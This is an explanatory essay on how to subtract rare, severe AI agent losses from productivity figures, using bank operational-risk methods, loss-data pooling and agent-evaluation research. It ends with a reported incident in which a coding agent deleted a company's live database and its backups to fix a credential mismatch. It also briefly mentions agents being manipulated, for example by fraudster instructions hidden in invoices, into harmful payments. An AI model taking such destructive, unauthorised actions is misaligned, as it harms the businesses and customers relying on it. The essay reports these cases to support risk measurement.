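# Charging rare, costly agent errors against measured AI productivity

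## What productivity figures for AI agents leave out

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools. It can pay an invoice, edit a database record, run code or send a message, whereas a chatbot only writes text for a person to use. Companies deploy agents because they work cheaply and fast, and most of their actions either succeed or fail harmlessly. But a payment is hard to recover once it has left the bank. An agent can save a little money on every task for months and then lose more than the total in one action. An agent's worth is therefore what it produces minus such losses, including those that have not happened yet.

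An *episode* is one bounded piece of agent work for one customer, from assignment to finish. A *harmful action* is an agent action that causes a loss outside the agent's own working state, whether the agent made a mistake or someone manipulated it. An agent that writes a faulty script, then spots and fixes the fault, has wasted some computing time, but if the same model runs the faulty script on the live customer database, it has taken a harmful action. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that a model that does no harm in a test environment can be costly on a company's live software and catastrophic in regulated finance.

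### How current measures score a catastrophic error

The simplest measure of an agent is its success rate, the share of a fixed set of test tasks that it completes. This rate counts every failure equally. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that it therefore does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of someone's files.

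*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the evaluator METR converts success rates into a task length. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take, runs the agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities of public models are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR had already warned in May 2026 that its task suite gave unreliable results for horizons above 16 hours. The time horizon measure counts a catastrophic error as a failed run, no worse than running out of time. If the agent meets the success criteria but breaks something they do not cover, the run counts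 as a success.

Cost per task is another common figure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matches the older GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields including finance, law and chip design, also reports cost per task. This cost covers running the model and excludes any damage the agent causes.

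OpenAI's GDPval benchmark comes closest to a productivity figure because it reports hours and dollars. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected real work from professionals in 44 occupations and gave models the same assignments. Other professionals in each field then compared the unlabeled results. The headline score is the share of comparisons, across 220 tasks, in which the model's work beats or matches the human's. A deliverable that would ruin the client therefore lowers the score no more than one that loses because of an ugly layout.

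The savings estimate assumes a worker who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the job by hand if the result is not good enough. The expected cost is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the cost of running the model, R the cost of review, w the model's win rate and H the cost of doing the job by hand. For GPT-5 the averages work out at about $0.76 for M, $86 for R, 39% for w and $361 for H. The expected cost is then about $307, a saving of $54 a task. Any failure, however bad, costs $361 here, the price of doing the job over.

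In an appendix, GDPval reports that experts re-examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost and rated roughly 3% of those failures catastrophic, meaning the work would have been harmful or dangerously wrong if used. The category includes insulting a customer, recommending fraud and giving a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 failed to win in no more than 61% of cases, so catastrophic failures made up less than 2% of all its deliverables. Patwardhan and colleagues assign no dollar amount to these failures and acknowledge that their savings estimate omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

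A rough calculation shows how much that omission could matter. If 1.8% of deliverables are catastrophic and the reviewer misses all of them, an average loss of about $3,000 each wipes out the $54. If the reviewer catches nine in ten, the average loss would have to be about $30,000. A wrong diagnosis could plausibly cost either amount. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and the catastrophic share may well be lower now, but ordinary quality still falls short too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on the research group Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met its standard for employees.

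Some measures do penalize errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives a model one point for a correct answer to a factual question, zero for declining to answer, and minus one for a wrong answer. This discourages guessing, but guessing is still common. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer, when it could have declined, to 59% of the questions it did not get right. But the penalty is the same for a wrong date in a footnote as for a wrong drug dose, and the test involves no actions.

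Rabanser and colleagues go further by grading the severity of the harm. An AI judge checks each task for broken rules, such as an unauthorized change or a wrong refund, and gives the worst violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. The safety score is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average weight of violations. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks. And because the weight can't exceed 1, a wrong transfer of $5,000 and a wrong transfer of $5 million get the same weight if the judge rates both as high severity. They recognize part of this problem. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would obscure rare catastrophes, and they treat any worsening in safety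 as a breach of a hard constraint.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, measure errors in dollars. They charge each answer the cost of running the model, a price for delay, and, if the answer is wrong, a fixed "price of error". In their medical diagnosis example, a malpractice suit costs about $500,000 and, by their assumptions, roughly one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a suit, so the price of error is $333. That is a sensible average, but a clinic that set aside $333 for each of ten errors would have only $3,330 to cover a $500,000 suit.

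### Why a few hundred tasks cannot show a rare error

Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in one of every 50,000 runs, on average. The chance that a test of n independent runs includes at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^n. This chance is small for tests of the size now in use.

| Test | Runs per model | Chance of at least one harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service tasks in Rabanser and colleagues (26 tasks, 5 runs each) | 130 | 0.3% |
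| GDPx (206 tasks, one run each) | 206 | 0.4% |
| GDPval (220 tasks, 3 samples each) | 660 | 1.3% |
| METR time horizon | about 1,000 | 2.0% |

If an agent does harm once in 50,000 runs, an evaluator would need about 35,000 runs for an even chance of seeing a single harmful action. With 1,000 runs and a success rate of 80%, luck alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points, while the harmful actions lower the true success rate by at most 0.002 points. The agent's score is therefore, for practical purposes, the same as that of an otherwise identical agent that never does harm. If a harmful action does occur in the 1,000 runs, the obvious estimate of its rate is one in 1,000, fifty times too high.

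METR gives a similar reason for not publishing a time horizon at 99% reliability. It would take many more tasks, and any broken ones would heavily affect the result. One failure in 50,000 is 500 times rarer than one in 100, and better statistics do not close a gap of that size. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed METR's figures with more flexible curves and got estimates that predict better, but they still rest on the same 228 tasks. The tests also leave out some causes of harm. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, exclude deliberate attacks on the agent, although manipulation can lead an agent to make a bad payment.

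### The vocabulary of rare losses

People who deal with rare losses professionally usually ask separately how often they happen and how large they are. *Exposure* is the amount of activity over which they count losses, such as episodes, payments or dollars handled. *Frequency* is the number of loss events to expect per unit of exposure or per year. If an agent handles 100,000 refund requests a year and gets 10 of them harmfully wrong, the frequency is 10 a year, or one per 10,000 requests. *Severity* is the size of a loss when one occurs. If nine of the ten bad refunds cost $100 each and the tenth costs $9,100, the typical severity is $100 and the average is $1,000.

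*Expected loss* is the average loss per period. It equals frequency times average severity when frequency and severity are independent, meaning that years with more errors don't also tend to have larger ones. For the refund agent, expected loss is 10 × $1,000 = $10,000 a year.

Other measures describe how bad a year could be. Suppose next year has 1,000 equally likely versions. The agent loses nothing in 900 of them, $10,000 in 90, $100,000 in nine, and $10 million in one. *Value at risk* (VaR) is the loss that the year's total has only a stated small probability of exceeding. Losses exceed $10,000 in ten of the 1,000 versions, so the VaR at 1% is $10,000. *Expected shortfall* (ES), also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases. The ES at 1% is the average of the ten worst versions, $1.09 million. If the worst version cost $100 million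 instead, the ES would rise to about $10.1 million, but the VaR would still be $10,000.

A distribution of losses has a *heavy tail* when very large losses are common enough for a few of them to dominate the total. If 999 losses are $100 each and one is $2 million, the largest makes up 95% of the total. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), this pattern is common among agents, with most failures benign and some catastrophic. If so, a company can watch its agent make hundreds of mistakes and learn little about what its mistakes will cost overall, because the loss that will make up most of the total has probably not happened yet.

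### What to subtract

With these terms, the productivity of an agent becomes a subtraction:

> risk-adjusted output = value produced − running and review costs − expected loss − tail charge

Every term is in dollars over the same period. The *tail charge* is the amount subtracted for losses beyond the expected loss. It is a separate term because a company pays its actual losses, not its average ones, and has to survive a year with a large loss. Zellinger and Thomson's formula includes a counterpart to the expected loss but not to the tail charge.

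Xu and colleagues arrive at almost the same sum from the side of insurance. In their scheme an insurer charges a premium of

(1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × CVaR₉₅

where CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and θ and λ set how much the insurer adds for the average and for the tail. Automation is worth having, they argue, when its benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of controls such as human review, and whatever risk the customer still carries. The open question in both versions is how large the last term should be. The hard constraint that Rabanser and colleagues favor avoids the question by forbidding instead of charging, and for some actions that is the better choice.

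An invented example makes the subtraction concrete. A company has an agent system that pays its invoices:

- It pays 1,000,000 invoices a year.
- It saves $2 on each, after running and review costs, or $2 million a year.
- It makes a harmful payment once in 50,000 invoices, so 20 times a year.
- Each harmful payment costs at least $5,000.

By the ordinary measures this system is excellent, with 99.998% of its payments causing no harm. The $2 million already accounts for the first two terms of the subtraction. A company might be able to measure the first three inputs within about a year of operation. The fourth is only a lower bound, and it causes most of the difficulty, because the worst payment in ten years might cost $50,000 or $50 million, which would require very different charges.

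Banks are the natural comparison because they have had to quantify this kind of event. They call it *operational risk*, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. For example, a clerk might pay the wrong account, or a trader might hide a losing position until it threatens the whole firm. Such failures are rare, and ruinous ones are rarer still, but supervisors required banks to hold capital against them, so banks had to record their losses and estimate those not yet in their records. An agent that pays invoices can fail in the same ways as a clerk, but thousands of copies of one model can make the same mistake at once, which thousands of clerks seldom do.

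## Deciding what counts as a loss and what it is counted against

An error rate means little unless we know what it is counted against. If an agent takes one harmful action in every 10,000, and its episodes run to 100 actions each, it does harm in about one episode in 100. A customer who runs 100 such episodes a day will suffer harm about once a day. A company that wants to charge losses against measured productivity therefore has to decide which outcomes count as losses and whether to count them per action, per episode or per day.

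### Model, customer or episode

The crudest option is to apply the same charge to every use of a given model. Xu and colleagues reject it because customers have different amounts at stake. They simulate four kinds of customer and assume average exposed assets of $2,000 where the agent only looks things up, $12,000 in customer support, $35,000 at a software company and $250,000 in financial operations. Under a flat charge, customers whose agents only look things up would pay for the losses of financial firms. The dollar figures are assumptions, but few people would dispute how the four kinds of customer rank.

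Insurers more often price by customer. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) call the usual measures, company size and revenue, crude. A large firm may run one bot that summarizes documents, while a small one runs many customer-service agents. Trout and colleagues would rather measure each customer's AI use, as some car insurers record how people drive. Their simplest measures are the number of calls to the model and the amount of text it processes. Neither tracks danger very well, since an agent can read a million words harmlessly and then empty an account with a one-line instruction. For monitoring, they also want to know how often an agent writes to outside systems, moves money or runs code, and those counts would measure exposure better.

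Xu and colleagues choose the episode as their unit. For each one they record the customer, the kind of task, the log of the agent's tool calls and messages, the value of the task, the assets exposed, the cost of review and the loss the customer could expect to claim. In their simulation, a charge per episode came much closer to the expected losses than a flat charge. The episode also suits measuring productivity because customers want finished work, so a company can count value per episode too and compare gains with losses.

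Past episodes are a guide to future ones only if the two are similar. Xu and colleagues argue that this similarity requires a *defined role*, meaning a fixed kind of task with limited permissions. One reason is that an insurer pricing an episode from its log must learn how losses depend on the log's features, which takes more past episodes when there are more features. A role caps the number of features by limiting which tools the agent can call and how many steps it can take, while an agent that may do anything has no such cap. Xu and colleagues concede that an insurer could compress its logs into a few numbers, but then neither the customer nor a claims adjuster could check why an episode got its price.

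Their proof also assumes that no loss exceeds some maximum. The number of episodes the insurer needs grows with the fourth power of that maximum, so doubling it requires 16 times as many episodes, other things equal. A company that bears its own losses doesn't have the maximum payout that an insurance contract sets, and a defined role alone won't give it enough history to price the worst losses.

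### Actions with side effects

Most steps in an episode can't hurt anyone outside it. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, prices single actions, and only those with side effects. An action is *side-effect-bearing* if it meets two conditions:

- Compared with doing nothing, it changes what is likely to happen to something outside the agent that the parties have named in their contract, such as a ledger, a database, a message to a third party or a security permission.
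- The agent alone cannot reverse the change freely and at once, within limits of time and cost that the parties have also agreed.

In a companion paper, *Insuring Every Action* (2026), Chen treats each action as a unit of risk and prices it before the agent carries it out. Payments, refunds, emails and code deployments count as actions, while reasoning and generating text do not. The contract's list of what can be harmed is important because harm to anything the parties forgot to include carries no charge.

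To work out how much risk an action adds, Chen compares it with a *safe default*, the least committing action that serves the same purpose. Instead of sending an email, the agent saves a draft. Instead of paying an invoice, it drafts the payment for approval, and instead of deleting a database table, it logs the proposed deletion. The parties fix these defaults in advance so that the operator can't pick a flattering comparison after seeing the charge. Chen calls the charge a toll:

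> toll = risk if the agent acts − risk if it takes the safe default

A negative toll counts as zero. "Risk" here is a single number that summarizes the possible losses. Chen's preferred version gives extra weight to large losses, but a plain average is enough for an example. Suppose one in 50,000 of the invoice company's payments is harmful, and each harmful payment costs exactly $5,000. If the agent pays directly, the expected loss is 10 cents per payment. If it only drafts payments and a reviewer catches nine in ten of the harmful ones, the expected loss falls to 1 cent, plus perhaps 2 cents in late fees. The toll is the difference between 10 cents and 3 cents, or 7 cents.

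The company can use the 7 cents to decide whether to let the agent pay without approval. To measure the agent's productivity, it needs the full 10 cents, because the company bears the whole loss, not just the part that a draft would have avoided. Neither figure includes the reviewer's time, which belongs under review costs.

When the charge is per action, an operator could lower it by splitting one payment into several, unless the contract adds them up. Some harms also take more than one action. For example, an agent might change a supplier's bank details at a fraudster's request and then pay a genuine invoice into the new account. Chen covers this in principle by following the loss to the end of the period, but someone then has to predict what the agent will do next. For a productivity figure, it seems best to total value and loss by episode and record the actions that have side effects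 within each one.

### How hard an action is to undo

Chen's definition sorts actions into two groups, but irreversibility is a matter of degree. Xu and colleagues score it from 0 to 1. Some of their values are:

| Action | Irreversibility |
|---|---|
| Read, search or dry run | 0 |
| Write to a file under version control | 0.10 |
| Database insert that can be rolled back | 0.20 |
| Write to a file without version control | 0.60 |
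| Delete with a way to restore | 0.70 |
| Send an email or other outside message | 0.80 |
| Committed payment | 0.90 |
| Permanent deletion | 1.00 |

They multiply the rest of an action's risk score by this number, so a read always scores zero. The rest combines how much the action affects, how uncertain its outcome is, when it comes in the episode, and how clearly any harm could be traced to the agent in the logs.

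In one worked case, a coding agent repairs a program that reads dates and then runs a migration that overwrites records in a live database. Eight of its ten actions score zero, the code edit scores 0.081 and the migration scores 0.621. The estimated probability of failure is 5.9% before the migration and 22.6% just after it. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss at the end of the episode is about $6,450. If the company required approval for any hard-to-undo step that would push the estimate above 15%, only the migration would need a person's approval.

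The scores are judgments, and Xu and colleagues tell users to change them where backups or approvals make an action easier to undo. The zero for searches looks too low, since a web search query can send a customer's name or a password outside the company. In their main test of the scale, leaving out irreversibility lowered the rank correlation between their score and the true failure probability from 0.948 to 0.751, a bigger drop than for the other factors they report. But the test doesn't settle much, because they ran it on simulated episodes in which they had generated each action's irreversibility from the failure probability, so a strong relation was bound to appear.

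### Expected harm in one episode

Two researchers at the US Federal Reserve have adapted a formula that banks use for loans:

> expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

If a borrower owes $1 million, has a 2% chance of defaulting, and would still repay 60% after a default, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.4 × $1 million = $8,000. For one episode of an agent's work, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, propose

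> expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity given harm × reach

Reach, which they call blast radius, is what the action can affect, in records, accounts or dollars. It includes permissions that the agent holds but seldom uses, since an attacker might use them, just as a bank includes credit that a borrower has not yet drawn. Severity is the magnitude of the harm times the share that the company can't put right:

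> severity = magnitude × (1 − probability of detection in time × probability of repair once detected)

The probability of at least one harmful action has the same form as the chance of seeing one in a series of test runs:

> 1 − (1 − h)^T

where h is the chance that any one step does harm and T is the number of steps at which harm is possible. With h = 0.0001, the probability is about 1.0% for 100 steps and 1.98% for 200. Nagaraj and Lee describe this growth as super-linear when h is small, which would mean that doubling the steps more than doubles the probability. In fact it slightly less than doubles, because some episodes contain two harmful actions and the formula counts such an episode once. Faster growth would need h itself to rise during an episode, for example because early mistakes lead to later ones. That may well happen with agents, but the formula holds h constant.

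When episodes are long, counting harmful episodes gives a much lower total than counting harmful actions. Over 10,000 steps, this agent takes one harmful action on average, but the chance that it takes at least one is only 63%. Loss estimates for agents that run this long should count harmful actions rather than harmful episodes.

To apply the whole formula, suppose the agent takes 100 steps and can reach 2,000 customer records, and exposing a record costs $50. The company detects 80% of leaks in time and can repair half of those. Severity is $50 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = $30 a record, so expected harm is about 0.01 × $30 × 2,000 = $600 an episode. Multiplying averages assumes the three factors don't worsen together, but an attack can worsen all of them.

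Nagaraj and Lee would object to measuring losses in dollars. A single episode can leak passwords, misdirect money and break a regulation, and they think there is no defensible way to convert an exposed record into a sum of money. They keep a separate figure for each kind of harm. A productivity figure in dollars can't separate harms this way, but a company can restrict it to costs that somebody pays, such as compensation and fines, and report the remaining harm next to it. For example, a patient whose medical history leaks may suffer far more than the settlement covers.

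### Recoveries, leaks and near misses

Suppose an agent pays $200,000 into the wrong account and the company gets $180,000 back a month later. Banks call the $200,000 the gross loss and the remaining $20,000 the net loss, and for years they disagreed about which to use. *Operational Risk* (2010), a consultation paper from the Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, reports on the practice of 42 banks. In their models, 43% used losses after all recoveries except insurance, 29% used gross losses and 14% used net losses, so similar events could produce quite different capital requirements. The Committee's current rule, *Standardised approach*, requires banks to use net losses, but they may deduct a recovery only once the money has arrived.

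Net loss is also the better measure for an agent's productivity, because it is what the company ends up paying. The hours staff spend trying to recover the money should be added, since the agent's savings are largely staff hours. But the company should also record the gross amount, because the next recipient may not return the money. Banks may leave out events with a net loss below €20,000, so a misdirected €10 million that is fully recovered can be missing from the data, even though it may be the bank's best warning. Anyone using Nagaraj and Lee's formula should start from gross amounts, because the formula already accounts for recovery and using net amounts would deduct it twice.

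By Chen's definition, emailing customer files to a stranger has a side effect whether or not the stranger opens them. The company will probably also have to pay lawyers and credit-monitoring services, and those costs count as losses under the bank rules. Fraud that might still result from the leak is harder to count. If there is a 2% chance that it will cost $500,000, the accounts will usually show nothing, because companies set aside reserves only for losses they consider probable. A fair estimate of the agent's productivity would subtract the expected $10,000, with corrections as facts come in. Banks already correct their reserves like this. Under the Basel Committee's rule, a bank that reserves €1 million for a legal case and settles for €1.2 million a year later adds only €200,000 to its recorded losses in the second year.

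When a reviewer stops a wrong payment, the company loses only the reviewer's time, but the attempt is still evidence about the agent. Suppose the invoice company's agent would make 20 harmful payments a year and a reviewer catches 18 of them. A record of losses alone would contain two, and a manager might conclude that the company hardly needs the reviewer. The company should therefore track the error rate both before and after review. Muermann and Oktem (2002), in *The Near‐Miss Management of Operational Risk*, proposed that banks study near misses as the chemical, health and airline industries do. Near misses should be easier to study with agents than they were with clerks, since software can log every rejected draft.

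### Unintended payments and other people's losses

An agent can cause a loss without exceeding its permissions. *An AI Agent Can Pass Every Check And Still Make A Payment* (Hinton, 2026) reports an example from Raja Hassan Fayyaz of Shufti, a company that verifies AI agents. An agent with permission to make payments of up to $5,000 sends $4,000 that the account's owner never intended to pay. A permissions check would miss this loss. Bank practice suggests a better test, which counts the payment as a loss because of its outcome. *Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (Laycock, 2011), an earlier edition of the rules by which banks pool their loss data, defines a loss event as a business process ending differently than expected because a person, process or system failed, or because of outside events.

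The loss may be smaller than $4,000, though. If the agent paid a genuine bill a month early, the company has lost only a month's interest. An owner whose agent bought shares as instructed may also insist, after the price falls, that nobody wanted them. The company should therefore judge intent by the instructions it gave beforehand, and treat a bad investment that followed them as an ordinary business loss.

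Fayyaz told Hinton that the cost of such a payment might fall on the account holder, the bank, the agent's operator or someone else, depending on contracts and payment rules. Banks count only the losses they pay for, so if an outside contractor covers the cost of a failure, the bank records no loss. A company that counted losses this way could raise its agent's measured productivity simply by writing contracts that leave losses with customers. Xu and colleagues note that AI providers already disclaim liability for many such losses.

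The narrow count is correct for measuring the company's own profit. To compare two agents, or to judge whether automation benefits people generally, an evaluator should include losses to anyone. If the wrong recipient keeps the $4,000, though, the money has only changed hands, and society loses mostly the cost of sorting out the error. A record of the full amount and who paid it allows either calculation.

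One mistake can also hurt many people. A wrong entry in a price list might lead an agent to issue 400 bad refunds of $100 each, which could be counted as 400 losses or one. Laycock treats a similar case, many mispriced transactions from one piece of bad reference data, as a single event, and the Basel Committee does the same for a data breach with many victims. The year's total is $40,000 either way, but counting 400 losses would make the agent's losses look small, frequent and predictable, when one fault cost $40,000.

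### The date of a loss

Banks record when an event happened, when they discovered it, and when the loss entered their accounts. They use the accounting date to calculate their capital requirements, but that date works badly for agent errors because companies replace models often. Suppose an agent corrupts some records in March, an employee notices in September, and the company pays compensation in January. By then a newer model may be doing the work, and its error rate would include the older model's mistake.

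To estimate an error rate, the company should count each loss against the episodes from the month when the harmful action took place. Recent months will then look safer than they were, because some of their errors have yet to surface. Discovery dates help the company estimate how many are missing. If half of all errors take more than three months to surface, the company can expect to find about as many more errors in the episodes from three months ago as it has already found.

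### The human error rate as a baseline

The invoice company's saving of $2 per invoice is measured against using clerks. If the company subtracts the agent's losses from that saving but ignores the clerks' losses, it assumes that clerks make no errors. Suppose the clerks would make 40 harmful payments a year and the agent 20, with each payment losing $5,000. The clerks would lose $200,000 a year and the agent $100,000, so switching to the agent would save a further $100,000. The comparison is fair only if both handle the same kinds of invoices under the same review. If the agent gets the routine invoices and the clerks get the disputed ones, the agent will look safer than it is.

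Human errors can also help estimate what an agent's errors cost. Trout and colleagues point out that a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so. The comparison works better for single errors than for the largest losses, because an agent can repeat a mistake many more times than a clerk before anyone notices. If one of the agent's 20 harmful payments cost $5 million, its losses for the year would be about $5.1 million, and the clerks would be far cheaper despite making twice as many errors.

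The company should therefore consider the baseline when deciding whether to use the agent. It should not use the baseline to reduce the money it holds for a bad year, because it will have to pay the agent's losses in full, whatever the clerks would have done.

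## Building a record of losses

A company that has run an agent for six months has at most six months of loss data. Banks also started with short records of their operational losses. The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) draws on loss data from 119 banks, only 24 of which submitted any from before 2002. Supervisors wanted to base capital requirements on past losses, so banks first had to start recording them.

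### How banks collected their losses

The Committee's first survey gathered losses from 30 banks for the years 1998 to 2000. The second, which the Basel Committee's *The 2002 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2003) describes, covered 89 banks and the year 2001. Roy-Larentry and Rivière (2003) put the total at 47,269 losses, or 531 per bank. The banks assigned each loss to one of eight business lines, such as retail banking or asset management, and to one of seven event types:

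- internal fraud, by the bank's own staff
- external fraud, including theft and cyberattacks
- employment practices and workplace safety
- clients, products and business practices, such as mis-selling
- damage to physical assets
- business disruption and system failures
- execution, delivery and process management, which includes payment errors

An agent's losses would fall under several of these categories. The loss is a process error if the agent pays the wrong supplier by mistake, but external fraud if it follows instructions that a fraudster hid in an invoice.

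Eight business lines and seven event types make 56 combinations, so the average bank had fewer than ten losses per combination. A single year can also be unusual. Damage to physical assets made up 29% of the money lost in 2001, and Roy-Larentry and Rivière link the category's growth to natural disasters and terrorist attacks, including those of September 11. The category's share was below 2% in the 2008 round.

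For that round the Committee asked for at least three years of data. Each loss came with a reference number, the dates on which it happened, came to light and reached the accounts, its business line and event type, the gross amount and any recoveries. The totals were very uneven:

| Losses | Number | Amount | Share of amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,595,318 | €59.6 billion | 100% |
| €20,000 or more | 171,882 | €53.7 billion | 90% |
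| The 20 largest | 20 | €17.6 billion | 29.5% |

A record of only the losses below €20,000 would have included 98.4% of the events but a tenth of the money lost. Among losses of €20,000 or more, process errors were the most frequent type, at 31% of events. Cases involving clients, products and business practices made up only 18% of events but 52% of the money.

To compare banks of different sizes, the Committee divided losses by total assets. The median bank had 0.82 losses of €20,000 or more per year for each €1 billion of assets, costing about €156,000. The Committee called assets, income and capital imperfect measures of exposure, and they are close to useless for agents. It once asked banks how many transactions they handled but dropped that question in the 2002 round. A company that wants to know how often clerks misdirect payments, as a baseline for its agent, therefore can't find out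 from these surveys, because they record the errors but not the number of payments.

### Pooling losses through ORX

Since one bank has few large losses of its own, a group of banks founded the Operational Riskdata eXchange Association (ORX) in 2002 to share data on them. They chose Switzerland for its confidentiality laws, according to *New multi-bank op risk data pooling venture*. After five years, ORX had 36 members and had recorded 63,554 losses worth €21.8 billion, according to *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*. The latest summary, ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data* (2026), uses data from 79 banks and a database of 1,292,110 events with gross losses of €674 billion.

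Banks don't like to tell competitors about their mistakes, so much of ORX's design protects their anonymity. In the edition of the rules Laycock prepared, members report the country of each loss but get back only the region, which makes it harder to guess whose loss it was. A new member's past losses enter the pool only when at least four banks are submitting history at the same time. A bank that leaves can't take its data with it. Members report every loss of €20,000 or more, and for losses of at least €10 million they add details such as the alleged causes. Each quarter they resend their whole history, so they can correct old entries.

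ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service* is open only to members. Members have to submit their gross income along with their losses, because a bank can't tell whether 200 losses are many or few for a competitor without knowing its size. In return, members can download the individual losses without the banks' names, compare themselves with other banks, and check their own estimates against the data.

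A similar pool for agents would also need to share the name of the model involved, which banks never had to do. Customers would want to know which models cause losses, but the companies that develop the models might be less willing to share that information.

### The four inputs

Banks that wanted to calculate their own capital requirement, under what the Committee called the Advanced Measurement Approach, had to combine four kinds of information. The invoice company could collect all of them:

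- *Internal losses* are the company's own, such as its 20 harmful payments a year.
- *External losses* come from other companies, through a pool or the press.
- *Scenarios* are experts' estimates of how often a specific bad event might happen and what it would cost. One might be that a fraudster changes the bank details of 500 suppliers in a night.
- *Business environment and internal control factors* describe conditions now, such as a recent change of model or a reviewer with too many payments to check.

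The fourth input is useful because past losses are a poor guide to future ones at a company that removed its reviewer yesterday. But there is no obvious formula for estimating the effect of an overworked reviewer in dollars, and the same problem will arise with agents.

Banks use scenarios to cover losses they have not had yet. In the 2008 round, 65 banks submitted 9,687 scenarios. At many banks, scenarios above €10 million outnumbered actual losses of that size by about twenty to one. That ratio can be realistic because each scenario might be very unlikely. If a bank has 20 scenarios and expects each once in 100 years, it expects one such loss every five years, so five years of records might well contain exactly one. The Committee found that, at banks using the advanced approach, scenarios and actual losses implied broadly similar frequencies of large losses.

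That gives slightly more reason to trust the estimates of bank experts, who had decades of rogue traders and failed computer systems to draw on. There is less reason to trust anyone's guess about how often an AI agent will empty an account.

### How loss records mislead

The minimum size for reporting a loss makes losses look rarer and larger than they are. Suppose the invoice company's agent makes 18 harmful payments of $6,000 and two of $40,000, for a total of $188,000. With a minimum of $20,000, the record contains only the two $40,000 losses. Compared with the true figures, the recorded frequency is a tenth as high, the average severity is more than four times as high, and the total is less than half as high. Banks could tolerate this because small losses made up only a tenth of the money they lost. A company shouldn't assume the same of its agent. The company also has less need for a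 minimum, because software can log every payment.

Losses that become public are a biased sample, a problem called *reporting bias*. Suppose companies suffer 1,000 small agent losses and 10 large ones, and the press reports 1% of the small losses and half of the large ones. The public record then has 10 small losses and five large ones, so a third of losses appear to be large when the true share is about 1%. Public sources also often leave out even major losses, according to previous research cited by McLemore and Mihov (2025). Their study of US banks, *AI and Operational Losses*, used 259,408 losses from confidential supervisory records, while two earlier studies that used public information had about 7,300 and 2,426.

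Reporting within a company also becomes more complete as staff get used to it. If an agent makes 20 errors every quarter and employees report five in the first quarter, 10 in the second and all 20 in the third, the agent will seem to have become four times worse. The Committee saw such swings in banks' early quarters of data and excluded those quarters from much of its analysis. It also suspected that external fraud fell from 44% to 26% of losses between the 2002 and 2008 rounds partly because banks had started tracking fraud before other losses.

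Outside data can also mislead because of *control bias*, which arises when other companies' safeguards differ from one's own. Suppose other companies let their agents pay without review and see one harmful payment in 50,000. A company whose reviewer catches nine in ten harmful payments should expect about one in 500,000, so copying the others' rate would make its agent look ten times too dangerous. If careful companies are more willing to join a data pool, the pooled rate could instead make a less careful company's agent look too safe.

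The other is *scale bias*. At the median rate, a bank with €100 billion in assets would have about 82 losses of €20,000 or more a year, and one with €10 billion would have about eight. Dividing the number of losses by bank size helps, but the median Japanese bank still had far fewer losses for its size than banks elsewhere. The sizes of individual losses don't easily apply to other companies either. A company that pays $500 invoices can learn how an agent fails from one that pays $500,000 invoices, but it should not copy the other company's loss amounts.

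Large losses also tend to appear late, because many of them go through the courts. Laycock lets a bank wait until a case settles before it reports the money it has set aside, since the other side might otherwise use the figure. Suppose an agent causes 99 bad refunds of $1,000 each and one privacy lawsuit that settles for $2 million three years later. The average loss appears to be $1,000 until the settlement raises it to about $21,000. By then the company will probably have replaced the agent, and it may have given the new one wider permissions because the old one's losses looked low.

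### Agent losses on public record

PocketOS makes software for running car rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a test environment. As Leib recounts in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), the agent ran into a mismatch in its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the live database and its backups, and deleting it took about nine seconds.

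The agent had an access token with full permissions, and it used an older command that deleted data immediately without asking for confirmation. Crane's company lost three months of reservations, and the disruption lasted about 30 hours. But Railway also kept off-site disaster backups, and once its chief executive and Crane were in touch, staff restored the data within 30 minutes. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), and Railway has since made such deletions reversible for 48 hours.

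Crane gave no dollar figure for the loss in Leib's account, and under ORX's rules the recorded figure might be small. Laycock counts a misdirected payment that is returned within five business days as a near miss, and tells banks to leave out overtime and any income they might have earned during an outage. By analogy, PocketOS might record only the compensation it paid customers and perhaps the cost of outside help with repairs. Those exclusions make sense for banks that want comparable figures, but a measure of productivity should include the hours spent cleaning up or chasing a misdirected payment.

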